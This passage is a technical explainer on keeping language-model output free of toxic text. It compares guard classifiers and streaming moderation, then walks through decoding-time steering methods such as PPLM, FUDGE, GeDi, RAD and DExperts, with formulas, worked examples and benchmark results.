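The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares several such classifiers. The first column of results is the average F1 score on seven English tests of chatbot replies. The second is the F1 score on the English part of RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts. Strict mode counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

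| Guard model | Unsafe replies | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67.5 | 37.6 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 65.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.4 | 74.8 |

The choice of mode matters a great deal for toxic language but hardly at all for unsafe replies in general. Qwen3Guard apparently labels much toxic language controversial, so a developer who wants to block insults should start with strict mode. Llama Guard's low scores may partly reflect its policy, which prohibits hate but not ordinary rudeness. Alibaba ran these tests on its own product, and RTP-LX contains prompts rather than replies, so a developer should repeat the comparison on replies from the model being filtered.

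Two guard models can also disagree about the same text. In their 2026 audit of web sentences, Stranisci and colleagues found a kappa of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3. When Llama Guard flagged a sentence that no training-data filter had caught, the reason was intellectual property or privacy in 69% of cases. A program that only needs to stop insults should therefore check the category as well as the verdict.

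OpenAI offers a free moderation service that returns a score for each of 13 categories. "Hate" covers attacks on protected groups, while "harassment" covers attacks on other targets, such as chess players, so an insult filter needs both. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. In tests from September 2024, the figure was 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment, compared with 0.950 for sexual content.

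Developers can request OpenAI's moderation scores along with a reply, but the service doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to check the results before showing the reply and to treat them as signals rather than automatic decisions. It also warns that thresholds may need adjusting when OpenAI updates the moderation model.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for developers with their own definition of offensive text. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take a written policy along with each text and reason about whether the text violates it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model got 46.3% right on an internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands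 of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

Reasoning about every reply is also slow and expensive, and TechInformed notes that this can limit continuous use. A developer could have a small classifier check every reply and send only the borderline ones to the reasoning model.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so anyone still filtering with it will need a replacement. They also cite evidence that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, about 80 English words. It would therefore have missed an insult later in a long reply unless the developer had split the text up.

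### Streamed replies

Most chatbots display their replies word by word. If a classifier has to check the finished text first, the user sees nothing until the whole reply has been generated. A 400-token reply takes eight seconds at 50 tokens a second, and a rejected first attempt doubles the wait. Generating several samples at once avoids the second delay, but the developer pays for all of them every time.

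OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after a streamed reply is complete. An application that has already displayed the text can delete it, but the user may have read it by then.

The alternative is to check the reply while the model is writing it. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking after every token reacts fastest, but it requires the most calls to the guard, and the guard often has to judge an incomplete thought. "All immigrants are criminals" looks like hate speech until the sentence continues with "was the slogan on the leaflet". The paper proposes checking at the end of each sentence instead.

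Frequent checks take a lot of computation with an ordinary guard model, which reprocesses the reply from the start each time. With a check every 32 tokens, a 512-token reply needs 16 checks, and the guard processes 4,352 tokens in total. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard keeps its earlier computations, so it processes each new token only once. A small classifier attached to its last layer then labels the text so far.

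To train the classifier, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each unsafe reply became unsafe. They cut replies off at successive tokens and had several language models complete them. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe already. The second condition matters because language models may continue a harmless opening with unsafe text.

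*Kelp* (2025) avoids this labelling by learning from verdicts on whole replies, and in its own tests it beat Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most datasets. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast whether a reply will become harmful, which could stop an insult earlier but could also interrupt a reply that would have been harmless.

Streaming guards have many chances to raise a false alarm because, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains, the usual tests count a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, independently of the others, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token replies. Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, since a word that misleads the guard once may well mislead it again at the next token.

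Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower overall than the version that reads complete replies. In 86% of 813 unsafe or controversial test replies, its first flag fell in the sentence human annotators had chosen. When the text included the model's written reasoning, the streaming version raised the flag within 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases.

Even when the classifier flags the right sentence, the user can already have seen half of it. A program can prevent this by holding back the most recent tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested a system called CARE with a 40-token buffer. When the guard model flagged the text, CARE went back, prompted the main model to reconsider and tried again, up to five times. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of a small Qwen model's replies rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with one judge model and from 64.7% to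 95.7% with another. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### When the filter blocks good answers

A false alarm does little harm if the next sample passes, but false alarms are often concentrated in certain requests. A student who asks how Nazi propaganda described Jewish people needs an answer that contains hateful ideas. If the classifier rejects 90% of good answers to that question, it will reject all four samples 66% of the time. Its false-alarm rate across all requests might still be 3%.

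The student may also get a worse answer without knowing it. If the first three samples quote the propaganda and the fourth avoids the subject, the filter returns the fourth. No refusal appears in the logs, so a developer who counts only refusals will miss the problem. A developer who also records the rejected samples can see which subjects the filter removes.

OpenAI warns that a classifier may flag a reply that declines a harmful request, because the reply discusses the harmful content. A program that resamples after every flag could then discard a good refusal and keep generating until the model complies in words that the classifier accepts. Showing the classifier the user's request along with the reply should make this less likely, and some guard models, including Qwen3Guard, can label refusals separately.

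## Steering each next word with the classifier

A developer who controls the generation step can use the classifier as the model chooses each word, instead of checking the finished reply. The program uses the classifier to score the text so far with each candidate word added, then lowers the probability of words that score badly.

### The rule and its derivation

Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token, and N the event that the text is not toxic. The base model supplies P(w | x), the probability of w after x. The developer wants P(w | x, N), the probability of w if the text is to be non-toxic. Bayes' rule connects the two:

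P(w | x, N) = P(w | x) × P(N | x, w) / P(N | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate. The program can therefore ignore it and rescale the results at the end so that they add up to 1. That leaves the base model's probability multiplied by P(N | x, w), which is what a toxicity classifier estimates when it reads the text so far with w added. Most methods also raise the classifier's score to a power ω, the control strength:

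steered probability of w ∝ P(w | x) × P(N | x, w)^ω

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A strength of 0 leaves the base model unchanged, and a strength of 1 gives Bayes' rule.

Take the opening "You are as clever as a" and suppose the base model considers only three words.

| Next word | Base probability | Classifier's score for "not toxic" | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.843 |
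| child | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.156 |
| rock | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

For strength 2, the products are 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405, 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 and 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4805, gives the last column. A blocklist couldn't reasonably ban "rock", but here the word's probability falls almost to zero. After "The path was blocked by a", the classifier would not rate "rock" as offensive, so the word would keep its usual probability.

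The rule adds ω times the logarithm of each candidate's score to that candidate's logit. A developer with several classifiers can add a term for each if the properties they measure are roughly independent.

With a strength of 1 and a perfect classifier, steering would produce the same mix of texts as generating many replies and keeping only the harmless ones, but without generating replies that are then thrown away. Strengths above 1 have no such justification. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, mention that such a multiplier departs from Bayes' rule and leave it out of their method. Most other researchers adjust the strength until the output looks right.

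### The cost of scoring every candidate

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so applying the rule literally to a 20-token continuation takes about a million classifier scores. A classifier such as BERT, which reads a text in both directions, has to process the whole text again for every candidate token. One that reads only from left to right can store its earlier computations and process just the added token, but it still has to run about 50,000 times for each token generated.

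FUDGE reduces computation by scoring only the candidate words to which the base model already assigns a high probability. PPLM and GeDi, the other two well-known methods from the same period, avoid scoring candidates one by one.

### PPLM: changing the base model's hidden states

The oldest of the three methods is *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019). Its classifier is a single layer that takes the base model's internal representations as input, so it has around 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained this layer on Jigsaw's Toxic Comment data.

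A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, stores a set of numbers for each token it has processed and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM changes these stored numbers, which are a kind of hidden state. The program first computes the next-token probabilities and the classifier's score. It then calculates the gradient, meaning how the score would change if each stored number changed slightly, and moves the numbers in the direction that makes the text less toxic:

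ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here H is the stored numbers, ΔH the accumulated change, g the gradient of ln P(N | H + ΔH) and α the step size. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. After three to ten of these updates, the model computes new logits from the altered numbers, and the program draws a word and starts again for the next one.

Without a constraint, the updates soon produce nonsense that scores well with the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises distance from the original next-token probabilities and draws each word from a blend of the original and updated probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues suggest giving the updated ones a weight of 0.8 to 0.95. They also discard samples with too much repetition.

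The gradient covers the whole vocabulary at once, but each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the large model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest GPT-2 took 0.06 seconds per token alone and 3.1 seconds with PPLM, about 52 times as long.

The first toxicity results were uneven. Dathathri and colleagues gave GPT-2 one-word prompts and measured the share of toxic samples. With PPLM, the share fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks". PPLM did much better against trigger strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text, reducing the share from 63.6% to 4.6%.

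In PPLM's sentiment experiments, picking the best of several ordinary samples worked slightly better than changing the hidden states. GPT-2 alone wrote text with the requested sentiment 19.3% of the time. Changing the hidden states raised this to 39.6%, picking raised it to 41.5%, and doing both raised it to 73.7%. Picking works well when the base model often produces suitable text, and most of what a language model writes is harmless. In Welbl and colleagues' tests after non-toxic prompts, PPLM reduced toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.25, while their output filter, with at most four samples, reduced it to 0.05.

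### Three tests of PPLM that disagree

Gehman and colleagues found a much larger effect, and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found almost no effect. All three groups used non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Test | Steered model | Samples per prompt | Words drawn from | Step size | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 10 | 10 likeliest tokens | 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.17 |
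| Welbl and colleagues | Their own, 1.4 billion parameters | 25 | Top 90% of probability | 15 | 0.44 to 0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | Top 90% of probability | 0.20 | 0.520 to 0.518 |

The first row doesn't compare like with like. Gehman and colleagues took only 10 samples per prompt with PPLM because it was so slow, but their figure of 0.48 for unsteered GPT-2 comes from 25 samples. If every prompt carries the same risk, a model that scores 0.48 with 25 samples would score

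1 − (1 − 0.48)^(10/25) = 0.23

with 10. If the risk is concentrated in some of the prompts, the figure would be higher, though never above 0.48. The true effect therefore lies between a fall from 0.48 to 0.17 and one from 0.23 to 0.17. After toxic prompts, the reported fall from 0.88 to 0.49 could be as small as 0.57 to 0.49.

PPLM also sampled from only the ten most likely tokens, whereas the unsteered model sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which can number in the hundreds. Many insults are unlikely words, so sampling from fewer tokens probably removed some of them regardless of the classifier. The difference in model size matters less, since Gehman and colleagues found similar toxicity in the small and medium versions of GPT-2.

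Tuning is the most likely reason for the gap between the other two tests. The problems above don't explain it, because both tests used the same number of samples and the same sampling rule. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using only 20 prompts, looking for the best balance between toxicity and fluency. Welbl and colleagues looked for the lowest toxicity that kept the predictions close to the original model's. Their step size was 75 times as large, and they used 15 updates per token instead of 10. But the same step size can have different effects in different models, and nobody varied these settings one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

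Even in the more favourable of the two evaluations, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability of Welbl and colleagues' model only from 0.87 to 0.76 after toxic prompts. With continuations of up to 100 tokens, the probability fell from 0.86 to 0.80.

PPLM is now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues needed 25 seconds to generate one 20-token continuation with it, compared with less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2 alone.

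### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished text

Bayes' rule requires the probability that the finished text will be harmless, but at each step the classifier's input is unfinished text. A classifier trained on complete comments has not learned how a fragment like "You are as clever as" tends to continue.

Yang and Klein train the classifier on unfinished text. They cut each training text after its first token, its second and so on, and give every piece the label of the whole text. A toxic comment of 20 tokens becomes 20 examples, all labelled toxic. The classifier learns that some harmless-looking openings often lead to toxic text, so steering can avoid them before an offensive word becomes likely.

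To limit computation, FUDGE uses a small classifier and scores only the base model's 200 most likely next tokens. It needs the base model's logits but not its hidden states, so a developer can swap in another base model that splits text into the same tokens.

Yang and Klein didn't test toxicity. Their clearest demonstration is poetry, where GPT-2 had to complete a rhyming couplet in the right metre. When the line needed a rhyme for "fear" and had three syllables left, the steered model wrote "pretty clear", where "pretty" is useful only because it leads to "clear". The steered model met all the requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM.

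Looking ahead should also help with insults, because the word that makes an insult possible often comes before the insult. But a program can check rhyme and metre against fixed rules, while toxicity labels come from people who disagree. The first few words of a text are also weak evidence. Many polite sentences begin "You are as", so a well-calibrated score at that point would be close to the average for all texts.

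### GeDi: one small model, two labels

Krause and colleagues replace the ordinary classifier with a small language model that can score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tune it on comments that begin with the label "toxic" or "non-toxic", so it learns to predict the next token under either label. During generation, the program runs the small model twice on the same text, once with each label, and compares the predictions.

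Suppose the small model gives "fox" a probability of 0.5 under the non-toxic label and 0.1 under the toxic one, and gives "rock" 0.05 and 0.4. If the labels are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the text is non-toxic is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 with "fox" and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.11 with "rock". A word that is equally likely under both labels scores 0.5, however common it is. The small model learned from online comments, so this scoring avoids favoring words just because they are typical of comments.

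Two runs of the small model produce the scores for all 50,000 tokens. A left-to-right classifier would need one run per token, which Krause and colleagues estimate would take about 10,000 times as much computation. In their timings, GeDi raised the time per token for the largest GPT-2 from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

The full formula covers the text as a whole. Writing X for the text including the candidate, t for its length in tokens, and T for toxic:

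P(N | X) = P(N) P(X | N)^(α/t) / [P(N) P(X | N)^(α/t) + P(T) P(X | T)^(α/t)]

The small model learns the scale α during training. Dividing by t keeps long texts from all scoring close to 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, but it also weakens the influence of any single word as the text gets longer. If α = 1 and the text has been neutral so far, "rock" would score 0.47 as the 20th token, and a neutral word would score 0.5. This small difference helps explain why GeDi uses a control strength as high as 30, which here would cut the odds of "rock" against a neutral word to about a fifth of their original value. As the first token, "rock" would score 0.11, and the same control strength would reduce its probability almost to zero.

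The training combines two losses:

loss = λ L_g + (1 − λ) L_d

L_g is the usual loss for predicting each comment's tokens given its label, averaged over those tokens. L_d is the average of −ln P(correct label | text), so it falls when the model gets better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary language-model training. The main experiments used a λ of 0.6, which made the small model a better classifier but a worse predictor of text.

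GeDi then keeps every token whose score is above a threshold τ, usually 0.8. It also keeps tokens in descending order of score until their steered probabilities add up to at least 0.2, so that at least one token always remains. All other tokens get a probability of zero. With the scores in the table for "You are as clever as a", GeDi would keep only "fox" and remove even "child", which has a neutral score.

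### How well GeDi works

Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 samples from each model, scoring toxicity from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic) and language quality from 1 to 4.

| Model | Toxicity | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| With GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| With GeDi, λ = 1 | 1.13 | 3.25 |

The toxicity scale starts at 1, so a fall from 1.45 to 1.17 removes about three fifths of the toxicity the raters saw. The extra classification loss didn't make the output less toxic, but its effect on quality may have been worthwhile. With 100 samples per model, small differences between the two GeDi versions mean little.

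The later comparison by Liu and colleagues is less favorable to GeDi. GeDi lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.217, a large reduction, but raised perplexity from 25 to 60. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, measured here with a larger version of GPT-2. A perplexity of 25 means each word was about as surprising as a random pick from 25 equally likely words.

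Human raters saw no loss of quality in GeDi's text in Krause and colleagues' test, yet GeDi more than doubled perplexity in Liu and colleagues' test, partly because the two tests generated text differently. Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token. Liu and colleagues drew tokens at random, so odd words could appear when steering had raised their probability. They also kept GeDi's recommended penalty on repeated words, which pushes the model towards words it hasn't used yet, but ran PPLM without one. Perplexity is also a crude measure of quality, since dull text scores well and a few garbled samples can raise the average sharply. Still, most products draw tokens at random, so Liu and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary use.

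### Reward-augmented decoding

By 2023, base models had become so large that the extra computation for a small classifier mattered less. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) went back to scoring candidates one at a time, but only the 20 or 50 most likely under the base model. Their scorer, or reward model, is the smallest GPT-2 with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number between 0 and 1, which is high for harmless text. They trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data with soft labels.

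Like FUDGE, the method (RAD for short) has to judge unfinished text. During training, the reward model predicts the final label after every token, and each squared error is weighted in proportion to the token's position. In a 20-token comment, the squared error after the last token counts 20 times as much as the one after the first. This weighting makes sense because the first token gives little information about the rest. The reward model reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computations.

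The steering formula is slightly different from the Bayes rule:

steered probabilities = softmax(z + βρ)

where z is the logits, ρ the rewards and β the control strength. This multiplies each probability by e^(βρ), so only the difference between two rewards matters. With β = 10, a word with a reward of 0.9 gains a factor of 2.7 over a word with 0.8, and so does a word with 0.2 over one with 0.1. The Bayes rule with a strength of 2 gives factors of 1.3 and 4. RAD therefore pushes harder between words that are both nearly harmless. At β = 100, a difference of 0.02 in reward changes the odds more than sevenfold, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

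Deng and Raffel tested RAD on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The table shows the versions with 20 candidates. The last column is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text, so a lower number means less varied wording.

| Model | Strength (β) | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.257 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10 | 0.076 | 12.5 | 0.81 |
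| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 0.005 | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 300 | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 65B | None | 0.215 | 10.4 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 65B | 100 | 0.081 | 12.3 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 65B | 500 | 0.019 | 28.6 | 0.70 |

The results look excellent at a moderate steering strength. But some of the improvement may come from the sampling rule, because restricting the choice to 20 tokens removes unlikely words even without steering. The table doesn't include results for an unsteered model with the same restriction.

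Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs of older methods because Perspective had changed since 2021. The new toxicity probability was 0.257 for unsteered GPT-2 (previously 0.520), 0.240 for PPLM and 0.055 for GeDi. These figures can be compared with one another, but the perplexities can't, because the paper lists 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2, which Liu and colleagues had measured at 25, while reusing their figure of 60 for GeDi.

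The relative increase in computation from steering depends almost entirely on the size of the base model. These are Deng and Raffel's estimates of the total computation per token, relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.0× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The PPLM figure is for one update per token. With the usual ten updates, it would be about 31×, closer to the measured times. For RAD with 50 candidates, the figure would be about 7× on GPT-2 Large but only 1.07× on LLaMA 65B. RAD also needs memory to store computations for every candidate, so generation can slow down by more than these figures.

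An overhead of 3% is very small, but the steering was also weaker on LLaMA. At a strength of 100, toxicity probability was 0.081, compared with 0.005 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that the tokenizer is the cause, because LLaMA splits words into different pieces from GPT-2. The reward model would then receive sequences unlike those it was trained on, making its scores unreliable. They recommend building the reward model from a small model in the same family as the base model.

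### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same product of probabilities. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images. Its small reward model predicts a reward for every possible next token in a single pass, much as a language model predicts probabilities, so the list doesn't have to be cut to 20 candidates. According to the paper, a developer often has the resources to fine-tune a model with one or seven billion parameters but not one with 70 billion.

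Other methods try to account for text beyond the next word. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes one called LTLA, which builds on a hidden Markov model. This simple model of sequences lets a program add up the probabilities of all possible continuations exactly instead of sampling a few. On GPT-2 Large, LTLA lowered toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8.

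That paper's comparison table makes the older methods look worse than they are. It lists the 2021 scores for GeDi (0.217) and PPLM (0.518) next to a newer score for unsteered GPT-2, so PPLM appears to double GPT-2's toxicity. On Deng and Raffel's rescored figures, LTLA beats GeDi by a factor of about four rather than 14, and it roughly equals RAD, which scored 0.014 at a strength of 50. The table's results for FUDGE are also puzzling, because its expected maximum toxicity is lower than unsteered GPT-2's (0.302 against 0.385) but its toxicity probability is higher (0.371 against 0.254). It is hard to say whether FUDGE helps with toxicity at all until someone reruns it and GPT-2 with the same version of Perspective.

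*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, still lists PPLM and RAD among the main examples of steering with a classifier. It also includes MIL-Decoding, which scores each token's toxicity in context and adjusts the probabilities accordingly.

Of these methods, PPLM needs the base model's hidden states and the rest need its logits. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, rather than the choice of words. It doesn't need the logits, but a developer who receives only finished text from a commercial service can't use it either.

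Nearly all the toxicity results described here come from base models that had no post-training. Deng and Raffel left instruction-following to future work. A steering method has less to correct in an assistant that already avoids most insults, but it could still damage the assistant's answers.

### Signs that steering is going wrong

Steering can only shift probability among the candidate next words. If "fox", "child" and "rock" all scored 0.1, steering at any strength would leave their probabilities unchanged, because the rescaling cancels the common factor. This is probably part of the reason PPLM helps so little after toxic prompts, where the text is already offensive whichever word comes next. An output filter can reject the whole reply, so it makes sense to keep one. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, toxicity probability after toxic prompts was 0.76 with PPLM, 0.31 with the filter and 0.23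 with both.

Another common symptom is that the text goes off topic. If every natural continuation scores badly, the model picks an irrelevant one. In a sample printed by Liu and colleagues, the prompt describes a couple in a photo booth, and PPLM continues with "kiss the smiling teachers who showed up to see her". The text can also start to resemble the second model's training data. When Krause and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards a negative tone with a small model trained on film reviews, 16% of the passages that should have read like a novel resembled film reviews. The figure was 3% for unsteered GPT-2 and 7% with the combined training loss.

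Excessive strength also produces repetition and garbled text, which a good average can hide. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment tests, PPLM had a perplexity of 142, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. They attributed PPLM's high figure to occasional very poor samples. Welbl and colleagues removed such samples before showing PPLM's output to human raters, so their quality ratings don't include its worst failures. A developer should read the samples with the highest perplexity and the least varied wording before choosing a strength.

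The hardest problem is that some harm is visible only once the sentence is complete. "You are as clever as a fox" is a compliment until the model adds "with a head injury". The classifier can still steer the model away from each of those last words, but the comparison is already written. Uncertainty about the ending can also cut the text short. Krause and colleagues found that one version of GeDi sometimes wrote very short samples that stopped in the middle of a sentence. Their explanation is that the small model can't assign a high probability of being harmless to a text that might still turn offensive, so ending early improves the score. They fixed this by starting with a probability of about 88% that the text was harmless and raising the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97.

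Steering can also make a sentence false. Suppose a student asks about wartime propaganda and the model has written "The poster called the refugees". The base model gives "vermin" a probability of 0.6, and "heroes" and "neighbours" 0.2 each. The classifier scores the three words 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With a strength of 2, the probability of "vermin" falls to about 2%, and the model will almost certainly tell the student that the poster praised the refugees. Perplexity would hardly change, and a toxicity score would improve. To catch such errors, a developer has to test the model on questions whose correct answers contain offensive words and check whether its answers are still true.

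## Steering with a model trained on offensive text

A language model trained on toxic comments can help steer a base model away from offensive text. The toxic model gives high probabilities to the words that tend to come next in such comments. Many of those words are common in online comments generally, so the developer also trains a matching model on harmless comments and compares the two models' predictions. A word that gets a higher probability from the toxic model than from the non-toxic one may be offensive, so the program makes it less likely in the base model's output.

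Liu and colleagues introduced DExperts, which uses a model trained on toxic text as the anti-expert and one trained on non-toxic text as the expert. It adds the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits to the base model's logits. GeDi makes a similar comparison but uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a classifier's score.

### The formula

All three models read the text so far and compute logits for the next token. The program then combines them:

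steered probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the base model's logits, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's and α the control strength. Written with probabilities, the same rule is

steered probability of w ∝ P(w) × [P⁺(w) / P⁻(w)]^α

The table applies it to the opening "You are as clever as a", with a strength of 2.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
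| fox | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.865 |
| child | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.130 |
| rock | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

"Rock" is a quarter as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert. Squaring that gives a sixteenth, so the weight of "rock" falls from 0.2 to 0.0125. "Fox" is twice as likely under the expert, which gives a factor of four when squared, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 2. The weight of "child" stays at 0.3. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.3125, gives the last column.

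The comparison can also show when an inoffensive word may lead to offensive text. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word, because its training text more often continues with violence against the woman. Steering makes "her" less likely here without changing its probability elsewhere.

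### Why the program first cuts the base model's unlikely tokens

Ratios of very small probabilities are unreliable. Suppose that after "You are as clever as a", the base model gives "spreadsheet" a probability of 0.00001, the expert 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.00001. These figures mean little, because the word hardly ever appears in such a place in the training text, but the expert's is 100 times the anti-expert's. A strength of 2 squares that ratio, which multiplies the word's weight by 10,000 to give 0.1, and the program would choose "spreadsheet" about 4% of the time.

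DExperts therefore first applies nucleus sampling's 90% cutoff to the base model's probabilities. It then applies the formula and samples from the remaining words, without a second cutoff. All three words in the example remain, because "fox" and "child" together reach only 80%.

The drawback is that DExperts can't bring back a harmless word after the cut, even if every remaining word is offensive.

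### The experiment with GPT-2

Liu and colleagues made both models by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Civil Comments. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. They left out the comments in between. They then steered GPT-2 Large with a strength of 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

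| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25 | 0.094 |
| With small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38 | 0.186 |
| With medium expert and anti-expert | 0.125 | 33 | 0.240 |
| With large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32 | 0.334 |
| With large anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52 | 0.248 |

The small pair, whose models have 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity as much as the large pair, though its text was less fluent. The second and third models can therefore be much smaller than the first, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

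People also compared samples from the large version with samples from unsteered GPT-2. They picked the steered sample as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than the unsteered one, and found the two equally fluent. A modest gap is unsurprising, because most of what GPT-2 writes after a harmless prompt is harmless even without steering.

DExperts needed only a small collection of comments to steer usefully. With about 650 comments (41,000 tokens) for each of its two models, it reduced toxicity to about the same level as GeDi did. Fine-tuning took around three minutes on one graphics processor. More data helped further, but a developer with an unusual definition of "offensive" could plausibly collect 650 examples by hand.

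### What the expert contributes

The expert alone does little to reduce toxicity. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from it, the toxicity probability was 0.464, not far below GPT-2's 0.520. The expert is mainly useful as a model of harmless comments, so that comparing it with the model trained on offensive text isolates toxicity.

Suppose the base model gives the word "dude" a probability of 0.01, while the expert and the anti-expert both give it 0.05. The word is typical of comments, toxic or not, so DExperts leaves its weight unchanged. Without an expert, the program uses the base model's logits in the expert's place, so the ratio is 0.01 to 0.05. With a strength of 2, "dude" loses 96% of its weight because it is informal.

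This probably explains much of the anti-expert-only version's perplexity of 52. Its text was also less varied than GPT-2's, with 0.73 distinct three-word sequences per word compared with 0.85.

An anti-expert alone also doesn't steer the model toward any particular kind of text. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to get positive continuations from negative prompts. With both an expert and an anti-expert, 36% of the continuations were positive, compared with 4% when they used only an anti-expert trained on negative text. Their toxicity tests used only non-toxic prompts, so they don't show whether the expert matters as much when the prompt is already offensive.

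### A description in place of a toxic model

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used the base model as its own anti-expert. The program runs the model twice, once on the text so far and once on the same text preceded by an introduction such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The introduction makes offensive words more likely, and the program penalises the words whose probability rises. The method requires no labelled comments or training.

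If Δ is a word's ordinary probability minus its probability after the introduction, the program multiplies the ordinary probability by

1 if Δ ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0

where λ is the control strength. Suppose the introduction raises "rock" from 0.2 to 0.5, lowers "fox" and leaves "child" as it was. With λ = 10, the weight of "rock" falls to 0.2 × e^(−3), or about 0.01. After rescaling, "fox" has 62%, "child" 37% and "rock" 1%. "Fox" and "child" keep their ratio of five to three, so the method doesn't disturb the choice between harmless words.

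The penalty depends on the difference in probability, not the ratio, so it is weaker for rare insults. An insult whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has become 11 times as likely, but with λ = 10 it loses only about a tenth of its weight. With λ = 100 it loses 63%.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using the 1,225 prompts that had led every model in the original RealToxicityPrompts study to write highly toxic text.

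| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
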